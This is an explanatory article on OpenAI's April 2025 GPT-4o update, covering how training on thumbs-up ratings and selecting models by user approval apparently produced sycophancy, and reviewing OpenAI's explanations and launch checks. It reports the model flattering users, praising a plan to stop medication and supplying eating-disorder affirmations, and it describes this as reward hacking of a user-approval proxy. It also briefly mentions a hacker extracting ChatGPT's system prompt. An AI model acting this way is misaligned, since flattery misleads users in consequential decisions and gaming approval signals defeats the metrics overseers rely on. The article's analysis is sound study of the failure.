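# The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025 and the use of user ratings in training

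## How ChatGPT learns from its users' ratings

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The company began withdrawing this version (the April update) on 28 April because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. Users reported that it had praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and had congratulated someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blamed several changes that had probably combined, including a new training score built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It is unclear how well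 the evidence supports that explanation. It is also unclear whether the episode is a small real case of a failure that some AI researchers expect on a far larger scale, in which people train systems to raise a number they can measure and fail to get what they wanted.

### How a chat model gets its manners

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The result, called a pre-trained or base model, contains a great deal of information but does not reliably give helpful answers. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

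Post-training is everything that turns this predictor into an assistant. In the year before the episode, OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o, each involving a new round of post-training. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers, written by people or by existing models, and train the model to produce similar ones. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training system scores them. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers but, unlike fine-tuning, no examples of good ones. The model can therefore arrive at answers that nobody wrote in advance, including some that score well for bad reasons.

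A score of this kind is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, each with its own weight. It says they measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. A program can check some of this, such as the result of a sum. Only a person can judge most of it, and no company can hire enough people to read every answer a model writes during training.

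The usual way round this is to train a second model to imitate the judges. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF; Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and control theory. The second model is the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the standard recipe: people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number such that the gap between the numbers predicts which one people will choose. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

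1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to pick either one. If answer A scores one point higher, about 73% of people would pick it, and if it scores two points higher, about 88% would. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no one has seen.

### One answer, one training step

Suppose a prompt in the training set reads: "My rent is 1,240 and my other bills are 385. That makes 1,525, so I can afford the flat. Good plan?" The correct total is 1,625. A model picks each token by a weighted random draw, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Say it points out the mistake in 60 tries out of 100 and congratulates the user on careful budgeting in the other 40.

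The training system has the model write one answer that corrects the user and one that congratulates them, then scores both. This simplified example uses two signals with made-up values. On correctness, the correction gets 1 and the congratulation 0. On predicted user approval, the correction gets 0.5 and the congratulation 0.9, since people enjoy being told that they have planned well. If correctness has a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.3, the correction totals 0.85 and the congratulation 0.27. The system then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the tokens of the better answer more probable and those of the worse answer less probable. Next time, the chances might be 61% for the correction and 39% for the congratulation. Over a very large number of prompts, these small changes together form the model's character.

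With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the congratulation would have scored higher, 0.72 to 0.60. This could happen without anyone writing a rule in favour of flattery or wanting it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's final behaviour.

The model also uses the internal numbers that changed to answer every other prompt. Training that makes it more likely to congratulate a user who asks about rent can therefore make it slightly more likely to congratulate users who ask about essays, business plans or quarrels with a spouse. As a result, a modest bias in the reward signal can change the tone of the whole product.

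### Paid raters and people with a button

The comparisons used to train a classic reward model come from people hired for the job. They follow written criteria, see two answers side by side, and usually judge replies to someone else's question. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up has no guidelines, usually sees one answer, and asked the question. The answer is often about the user. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who helped develop these methods. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, "especially when the user does both", and that researchers have paid too little attention to the choice of whether one person should do both.

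ChatGPT's rating buttons also shape what users can tell OpenAI. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, examined ChatGPT's interface as of May 2023 and surveyed 526 people. Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down opened a comment box with a few tick-boxes, and users who asked for a second response could rate it as better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that this design encourages quick, individual ratings of the system's performance and discourages discussion among users about what the system should do.

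User ratings are still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users provide these ratings for free. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe an earlier success in which OpenAI took answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, added comparisons from labellers, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5. OpenAI was therefore already using user feedback in training before April 2025. The April update added another reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This is one form of what can be called a user-feedback signal, a score derived from what users of the product do.

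OpenAI has not described how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a score. Lambert infers that the company trained a reward model to predict which thumb a user would press, and remarks that such a model would have to learn from single answers instead of pairs. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, a preference between them reflects differences in the answers, whereas a single thumbs-up also reflects other circumstances, such as the type of request. People who ask for a birthday poem may press thumbs-up more readily than people who ask about a tax bill, however good the tax advice is.

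### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Users usually rate an answer within moments of receiving it, before they see its consequences, which they may never trace back to the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and elsewhere, examined how this affects the ratings. It used an automatic classifier to sort more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average when the transcript contained signs that the user had come to believe something false through the conversation. It was far below average when there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's words against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

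The two results are consistent because people mark an answer down for bad consequences when they find out in time and come back to complain, but someone who has adopted a false belief has, almost by definition, not found out. The data are limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, they suggest that a thumbs-up is weak evidence of truth precisely when the user cannot judge whether the answer is true.

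Ratings leave out people who press neither button. If a thousand people receive an answer, eighteen press thumbs-up and two press thumbs-down, the approval rate is 90% but reflects only twenty people. Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary traffic. Lambert says people press thumbs-down in frustration, but admits to having long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey cannot show how people who give ratings differ from those who don't, because they sought out people who already gave feedback.

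### Agreement, warmth and flattery

AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's own interests call for correction. That condition matters because agreement and praise are often correct.

A rough way to tell flattery from warranted agreement or warmth is to imagine that the user had hoped for the opposite answer, and consider whether the substance of the reply would change. If someone asks whether the First World War began in 1914, "yes" is warranted agreement, because the date is the same whatever the user hoped. If someone whose father has just died asks for help with a death notice, a sentence of condolence before the draft is warmth, because the advice on the notice would also stay the same. If someone asks whether a poem made of clichés is ready for a magazine and is told that it is stunning, the reply is flattery,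 because the verdict would change with the user's hopes.

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, which can be measured against an answer key. They note that others include emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement and excessive praise. Most of what people objected to in the April update fits this broader definition, for which there is no answer key. Anthropic has tried to measure the broader kind in conversations where people ask Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold a position when challenged, speak frankly and give "praise proportional to the merit of ideas". It found sycophancy in 9% of those conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about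 spirituality.

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy before the April update. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave, and the version of 12 February 2025 has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It says the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The facts in an answer should not change with the way the user phrases the question. When users ask for criticism of their work, the model should act as "a firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". One example is a haiku about a late-night McRib in a hotel room. A friendly reply that praises its vividness breaks the rule because it doesn't mention that the poem lacks the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables.

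The February version allowed white lies "necessary for being a good conversational partner". The next version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 11 April, kept the section on sycophancy but withdrew that permission. Two weeks later, OpenAI released a model that broke the stricter standard. The company had acknowledged in the April version that its products did not yet fully match the rules. Publishing the rules could hardly make the products match them, because agreement with the Model Spec is one of several considerations in reinforcement learning, and another is whether users like the answer.

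### Proxies and Goodhart's law

At a hypothetical telephone helpline, the managers want callers' problems solved but cannot easily measure that, so they count the calls each employee completes in an hour and pay a bonus on the count. The count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. At first it works. Employees drop the small talk, the queue shrinks, and more people get help. Once the easy savings run out, employees can raise the count only by hurrying callers off the line with their problems half solved. The count keeps rising while the number of solved problems falls, which is called proxy failure. One employee discovers that a call transferred to an empty extension counts as complete, and transfers all the hard ones. When a model does the equivalent, earning a high reward in a way its trainers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

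This general observation is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert quotes both this original and the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before the helpline introduced its bonus, the busy employees were probably the ones who solved the most problems, but afterward being busy was no longer a reliable sign of solving problems.

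ChatGPT's answers are meant to leave people better off. A thumbs-up is a proxy for that benefit, and a reward model predicts the thumbs-up, so its score is, in Lambert's phrase, "a proxy for a proxy". Lambert distinguishes the failure of such a proxy from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Testing on new data reveals overfitting but not proxy failure, because the model really has become better at earning approval, from new users as much as from old ones. A company that checks the model by collecting more ratings will therefore see an improvement even if users are no better off.

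Georgetown Law's brief calls the April update a case of reward hacking, in which the system learned to please users in the moment instead of helping them. That label fits if the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the update also changed how ChatGPT handled memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its own diagnosis an early assessment.

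## OpenAI's two accounts of the failure

OpenAI's explanation changed twice in about a week. An employee first blamed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The company then blamed short-term feedback from users. Three days later, it said that several changes had probably combined to cause the failure.

### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) reported that the new version was available only in ChatGPT, not to outside developers, and that OpenAI gave no benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better timing in saving memories (facts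 about a user that ChatGPT keeps for later conversations), and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. It does not list a new reward signal.

Staff spent the weekend monitoring early usage and feedback. OpenAI later wrote that by Sunday 27 April the model clearly wasn't behaving as the company had expected. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model. Changing the prompt is quick because it requires no retraining, but it is also a weak remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, notes that system prompts affect answers less than post-training does.

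According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its prompt and to have compared it with the later one. Willison (2025) also compared the two versions, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and that other observers said it was much older than the April update. The old wording had briefly been suspected, especially because Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, had written that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

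On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, spreading the change over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. According to Fortune, Altman wrote on the afternoon of Tuesday 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully reach paying users later that day. OpenAI published its first explanation that night and a much longer one on Friday 2 May.

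### From one cause to several

In a two-sentence explanation on 29 April, OpenAI said it had adjusted ChatGPT's default personality to make it feel more intuitive. It wrote that in doing so it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". Joanne Jang, the company's head of model behaviour, gave a similar account when she took questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. According to VentureBeat (2025), Jang said that excessive praise can emerge when a team tries to make a model more usable and gives too much weight to feedback such as thumbs-up, and acknowledged this as a mistake.

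By 2 May OpenAI's account had become more complicated. The company often builds an update by testing many small adjustments separately, combining them into one model and then evaluating the result. The changes in the April update, which covered user feedback, memory and fresher data among other things, had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

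OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

In this account, OpenAI makes two separate claims about the ratings. The first is that adding a new signal weakened the influence of the primary signal, which could happen with any new signal given enough weight. The second is that users reward agreement, which applies specifically to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI did not call the ratings the sole cause or even the main one. Its word "amplifying" suggests that the ratings strengthened a shift that also had other sources.

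It is also hard to see how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward signal. Memory changes the model's input and fresher data changes what it is trained on, but neither scores its answers. Perhaps training on new data undid behavior that the primary signal had reinforced earlier, or OpenAI was using "these changes" loosely. OpenAI did not explain the mechanism or say what the primary reward signal was.

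### Was the thumbs signal new?

The two posts are hard to reconcile on whether training on user ratings was new. On 29 April OpenAI described it as part of its usual method, in which it starts from the principles in the Model Spec and teaches its models to apply them partly by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". On 2 May it wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" from the same kind of ratings. Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings in this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

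Both descriptions could be true, because ratings can influence a model without being a reward. Staff might use them to find bad answers and write better ones for fine-tuning, or to choose between two candidate versions. OpenAI had already used answers that users flagged to train GPT-4, and in August 2024 it wrote in its release notes that it was experimenting with "new research methods based on user feedback". On this reading, ratings influenced models indirectly until the April update made them a reward. But "additional" could also mean that OpenAI already had a reward signal based on thumbs ratings and added a second.

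If the April update was the first to reward thumbs-up ratings directly, the timing supports the ratings explanation, because the sycophancy appeared when the new reward was introduced. If OpenAI had already been rewarding thumbs-up for months, the ratings alone cannot explain why ChatGPT changed that week. The weight given to them, or one of the update's other changes, would then be a more likely cause.

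Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, Fortune reported, which further complicates the timing. The update before April's came out on 27 March. If that version also flattered people too much, some of the flattery came before the signal that OpenAI says it introduced in April. The GPT-5 report says OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of "the model that remained in production". This is only weak evidence of an earlier problem, since the company could have made the change as a precaution.

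### An explanation without measurements

The direct way to test OpenAI's explanation is an ablation, which means retraining the model without one of the changes and checking whether the behaviour goes away. OpenAI named three changes, so there are eight possible versions to compare, from none of the changes to all three. Comparing how often each version flatters people would show whether the user ratings caused the problem alone, caused it only in combination with other changes, or contributed very little. Only OpenAI has the data and the model needed for this, and neither post reports such a comparison.

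The posts also omit the weights of the reward signals before and after the update, and any score for how sycophantic the April update was. OpenAI published sycophancy scores in its GPT-5 report in August, but the GPT-4o version it tested was the most recent one at the time, so nobody outside the company can use those scores to compare the April update with the version before it.

OpenAI was writing under pressure, a few days after withdrawing a product that people were mocking. It had an interest in explaining the failure as an unforeseen interaction between well-meant improvements rather than a deliberate attempt to make ChatGPT more popular. Lambert says that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI believed the change was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the backlash. He disagrees and calls it a simple error in training and evaluation, partly because people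 who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories said that keeping users coming back was not remotely on their minds. Their testimony is useful, but like OpenAI's posts it comes from insiders, and reporters later found out more about the role of return visits.

OpenAI's statements also got simpler with time. In a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) released on 1 July, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company trains the model to answer in ways that would elicit more thumbs-up, and that this can produce sycophancy "if balanced incorrectly". His explanation left out memory and fresher data, which OpenAI had cited earlier. Chen's remark is not a second piece of evidence for the ratings hypothesis, since it is the same company retelling its own diagnosis for a general audience. It does bear on the puzzle about novelty, because Chen described training for thumbs-up as an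 ongoing practice rather than a one-time experiment in April.

In its 2 May post, OpenAI wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, but Altman had announced it on X on 25 April. The company may have meant only that it published no blog post. Even so, the discrepancy is a reason to read the 2 May post as a quick reconstruction, which is also how OpenAI presented its causal claims, and not as a finished investigation.

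The post is much better evidence about the review before launch. OpenAI knew its own procedures and decisions firsthand, and most of what it disclosed about them was embarrassing. A company trying only to protect itself would be unlikely to volunteer that its testers had felt something was wrong. Willison compared the post to a good report on a service outage.

### Four checks before launch

OpenAI described four kinds of check for new versions of a model. The first is offline evaluation, in which staff run the model on fixed sets of prompts and score its answers. These tests cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The April update's results "generally looked good", including on tests of behaviour, but none of the tests was designed to track sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that the tests had not been broad or deep enough.

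OpenAI had reason to foresee this gap. The Model Spec's sycophancy section had worked examples that staff could have turned into test prompts. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point to Fortune the day before the rollback, calling it "concerning" that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. Other researchers had already published sycophancy tests, and Georgetown Law links to two sets. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the launch review.

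Even a good sycophancy test would have missed some of the problem, because ChatGPT may answer differently when it has stored memories about a user, and a fixed prompt from a blank account doesn't show this. Lambert points out that to test features like memory, OpenAI would have to invent users who together represent all normal use, which is almost impossible.

Hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", is meant to catch problems that fixed prompts miss. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend significant time talking to each new version and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. Some testers said that the April update "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly warn about sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

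This was the only one of the four checks that OpenAI says picked up a sign of trouble, but it can miss problems that ordinary users would encounter. Lambert suggests that many people at leading laboratories use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, so their experience is unlike that of an average user. A model designer testing a chatbot at work is also unlikely to be in the same state of mind as someone asking it whether to leave a marriage. OpenAI admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although more people were using ChatGPT for it than a year before.

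OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mainly test whether a malicious user can get the model to do direct harm. In the April update's typical failure, the user had no bad intentions and the model encouraged a bad plan. The evaluations did include questions about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, which are closer to the reports of ChatGPT praising someone for stopping medication. OpenAI did not publish the April update's results on these questions, so it is unclear whether the model answered them well or whether the questions were too unlike what people really ask. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks whether they help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and has people attack them to find weaknesses, but these methods are even less likely to detect excessive praise. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more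 to track progress than to block launches.

The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The company looks at thumbs ratings, usage patterns, and which of two answers people prefer when shown both. The test can show whether people like a new version, and the users who tried the April update seemed to like it.

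OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward and then used the same kind of ratings to judge the model, so higher ratings could not show whether ChatGPT had become more helpful or only more flattering.

Averages also hide rare cases. Suppose a new version is slightly more pleasant for 999 people and encourages the thousandth to stop taking a necessary medicine. Average approval goes up, and the thousandth person may well press thumbs-up too. Chen said on the company's podcast that only a small fraction of heavy users had flagged the problem and that most users had not noticed it. Chen cited this as evidence that OpenAI had caught the problem early, but it may also explain why a small test on ordinary users gave no warning.

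### Why OpenAI launched anyway

By the end of the review, the update had done well in offline evaluations and A/B tests, but some testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI framed the decision as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

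Lambert finds the decision easy to understand. He estimates that a review like this produces hundreds of signals, and AI researchers make their careers by improving measurable scores. When nearly all the numbers are good, trusting a gut feeling seems risky. Lambert adds that models that feel odd are common, and that it can be very hard to say exactly what is wrong with one. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

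How unreasonable the decision was depends on how often testers felt that something was slightly off about an update, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Ignoring them in April was defensible if they felt this about most updates, including the ones that turned out fine, but reckless if they rarely complained. The company also hasn't said how many testers objected, how strongly, or who made the final decision. Georgetown Law's list of open questions from July 2025 includes who authorised the release and how well a model had to perform before OpenAI would deploy it.

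The post does show that OpenAI gave some kinds of evidence more weight than others. A failed safety test could block a launch, but no formal rule allowed a bad personality to block one. OpenAI had hired people with good judgement to catch problems its metrics missed, then discounted their judgement because it conflicted with those metrics. But one would expect testers to disagree with the metrics when they catch such problems.

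### What OpenAI promised

Between them, the two posts contain more than a dozen promises. The main ones were to:

- revise how the company collects and uses feedback, so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction";
- change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch review, and write better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec;
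- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give hands-on testing more weight, and improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before general release;
- offer users several default personalities and ways to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour in real time;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

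The promise about blocking launches addresses the April decision most directly, because under that rule testers' doubts could have been enough to stop the update. OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object or who would decide whether they were right, so it could keep its promise to consider such doubts and still overrule them. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

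Most of the longer list from 2 May concerns how to detect a sycophantic model before releasing it. OpenAI said much less about how to avoid training one, although it had attributed the failure to training. According to VentureBeat, Jang told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt to teach a model to disagree gracefully and that the company was relying more on changes to training. Jang gave no specifics about the reward signals.

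OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop rewarding models for thumbs-up ratings. Long-term satisfaction might be a better target than a reaction in the moment, but the company would still have to infer it from what users say and do, so it would be another proxy. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It did not say what it had changed, or whether thumbs ratings were still part of the reward.

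## What reporters, users and critics found

OpenAI's posts explained how the company reviewed the April update, but not how engineers had arrived at that version. The fullest account of that is a New York Times investigation from November 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

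### How HH won

Engineers had built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these on some ChatGPT users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

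Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, who oversaw the April update and became head of ChatGPT that year, said that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial at the time. Researchers had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some saw no reason to care whether anyone used the product.

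This complicates Lambert's defence of OpenAI, which relied partly on people who train model behaviour saying that they weren't thinking about user retention. That may well be true of them. But if the trainers build several candidate models and product staff choose the one that brings the most people back, the process favours habit-forming models even if nobody intends it to.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the hands-on testing. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics and released HH on Friday 25 April.

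That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement of 2 May that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Slack discussion may have happened outside the formal test, or the decision-makers may have heard only that something felt off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the channel before they describe the decision but give no date for it, and employees looking back after seven months may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Overruling a team that had named the exact fault, one that the company's own Model Spec forbids, would be much harder to excuse than taking a risk despite vague unease.

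By Sunday OpenAI had decided to drop HH, the April update, and go back to GG, the version from late March. On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco and reviewed what had gone into HH. They concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

The Times published this finding in November, but the employees were most likely describing the same early diagnosis that OpenAI gave in the spring, so it is probably not a later confirmation. The war room met on 28 April, the day before OpenAI blamed short-term feedback in its first post and four days before it added memory and fresher data to the explanation in its second. The employees' wording is also looser than OpenAI's. Staff could give weight to popular exchanges either by turning thumbs into a reward signal or by using well-rated conversations as examples for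 fine-tuning.

### Reward, selection, launch

Taken together, OpenAI and the Times describe users' approval acting at three stages, and the evidence is not equally good for each.

User approval was part of the reward during training, as OpenAI said on 2 May. The war-room finding reported in the Times is consistent with this. Both accounts come from inside the company, and neither includes a measurement of how much the reward mattered.

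After training, user approval helped decide which candidate model would go forward, though only Hill and Valentino-DeVries report this, citing the four employees. OpenAI had described the A/B test as a check on one promising model and did not mention comparing several. The Times's version is more believable because OpenAI was already releasing versions that users liked for that reason. In August 2024 it announced a GPT-4o update that, according to its experiments and feedback, users "tend to prefer", and admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the new answers differed.

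Choosing between models based on user tests can produce a flattering model even if training never uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Suppose engineers make five candidates that are equally useful but differ in how much they flatter. If flattery makes people slightly more likely to return, the most flattering candidate will tend to win a test that measures return visits. This effect is limited because engineers can only choose among the models they have already made, whereas training on a reward can make a model more flattering than any of the original candidates. But flattery can still increase over repeated rounds if each new set of candidates is based partly on the last winner. OpenAI has not said whether its updates work this way.

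Finally, approval was the argument for launching. This is the best supported of the three, because OpenAI and the employees tell the same story.

If a company removed thumbs ratings from the reward but changed nothing else, it would still choose models by what users liked and treat user approval as a reason to launch them. Much of the criticism after the episode addressed different stages of this process, so people who agreed that OpenAI had made a serious mistake often disagreed about how to fix it.

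### What users saw

The business plan for "shit on a stick" became the best-known example. A Reddit user posted the prompt and reply, writing in the title that ChatGPT had advised putting $30,000 into the idea. In the passage that Willison quotes, ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". It also credited the user with thinking through production, safety and marketing, and singled out a product called "Personalized Piles" as likely to go viral.

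The reply about stopping medication was more alarming, but VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) traces it to an example prompt by AISafetyMemes, an account on X that often criticises AI. The prompt's fictional speaker had stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for the radio signals. ChatGPT thanked the user for their trust and replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

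Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, wrote to ChatGPT in deliberately misspelled, ungrammatical English and asked it to estimate his IQ. ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145 and added that comparing him to most people "almost insults the quality of mind you're aiming to develop".

Several other famous replies also went to users who were baiting the model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley, and ChatGPT answered that this was not wrong. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT provided. In an example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user who asked about a "soggy cereal cafe" was mocking the model.

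A prompt written as a trap can still reveal a real fault, since somebody who sincerely typed the words about radio signals could have received much the same answer. Joke prompts are weaker evidence, because praise for a ridiculous business may just continue the joke. Reports of ordinary use are therefore in some ways better evidence. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for feedback on ideas for an outline, with no intention of testing the model, and reading that the material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the praise at first, but it made the feedback useless, and Goldman began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever say that an idea was second-rate.

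### Why screenshots cannot give a rate

These examples don't show how often the April update flattered people. Calculating a rate would require counting both the flattering answers and all answers, and screenshots are only a biased sample of the flattering ones, because people post replies that are funny or frightening. They may also have tried a prompt several times before getting a reply worth posting, and a screenshot may not show earlier messages, stored memories or personal instructions that shaped the reply.

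The size of ChatGPT makes the problem worse, because social media might have looked much the same whether a reply was rare or common. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had held one conversation with the April update, a reply that occurred once in 100,000 conversations would have occurred 5,000 times, enough to fill a newsfeed for a weekend. A reply that occurred in one conversation out of ten would have occurred 50 million times.

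Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, said that when the update came out, he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories" of intelligence and consciousness by email each day. This is better evidence of a change than a screenshot because the same person was counting before and after. But Leahy called it purely anecdotal, and the inbox of one well-known AI critic is an unusual sample.

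To estimate properly how often the model flattered users, researchers would need to run a fixed set of prompts many times on a known version and grade every answer by the same definition of flattery. They could then compare the April update with the version before it to see how much the rate had changed. The prompts would also have to resemble what people really ask if the results were to show how often users met the problem. Anthropic reported a rate of this kind when it found sycophancy in 9% of Claude's personal-guidance conversations, but that figure covers another company's product and a particular kind of conversation.

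*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a later audit of ChatGPT, ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns each on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the ordinary chat page and the API, the connection that outside developers use. Two graders scored the answers. A second test of the same API connection two months later found that its behaviour had completely reversed. This shows the main difficulty with such audits, which is that a measured rate applies only to one version on one date, and a product's name is not enough to identify the version.

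Outsiders had only a few days to test the April update, because after the rollback only OpenAI could do so. Accounts differ on whether developers ever had access to it. Neowin reported that the update was available only in ChatGPT, but The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted that one API address still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model.

### The hidden instructions before and after Sunday

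Pliny the Liberator posted the original leaked system prompt on the evening of the launch (pliny, 2025, *Create ChatGPT_4o_04-25-2025.txt*). Most of it deals with tools for searching, drawing and writing code. The one short paragraph about personality instructs the model to match the user's vibe, show "genuine curiosity" and, when natural, ask a simple follow-up question.

The replacement Willison quotes drops the language about matching the user. It instructs the model to avoid flattery, engage "warmly yet honestly" and maintain "professionalism and grounded honesty that best represents OpenAI and its values".

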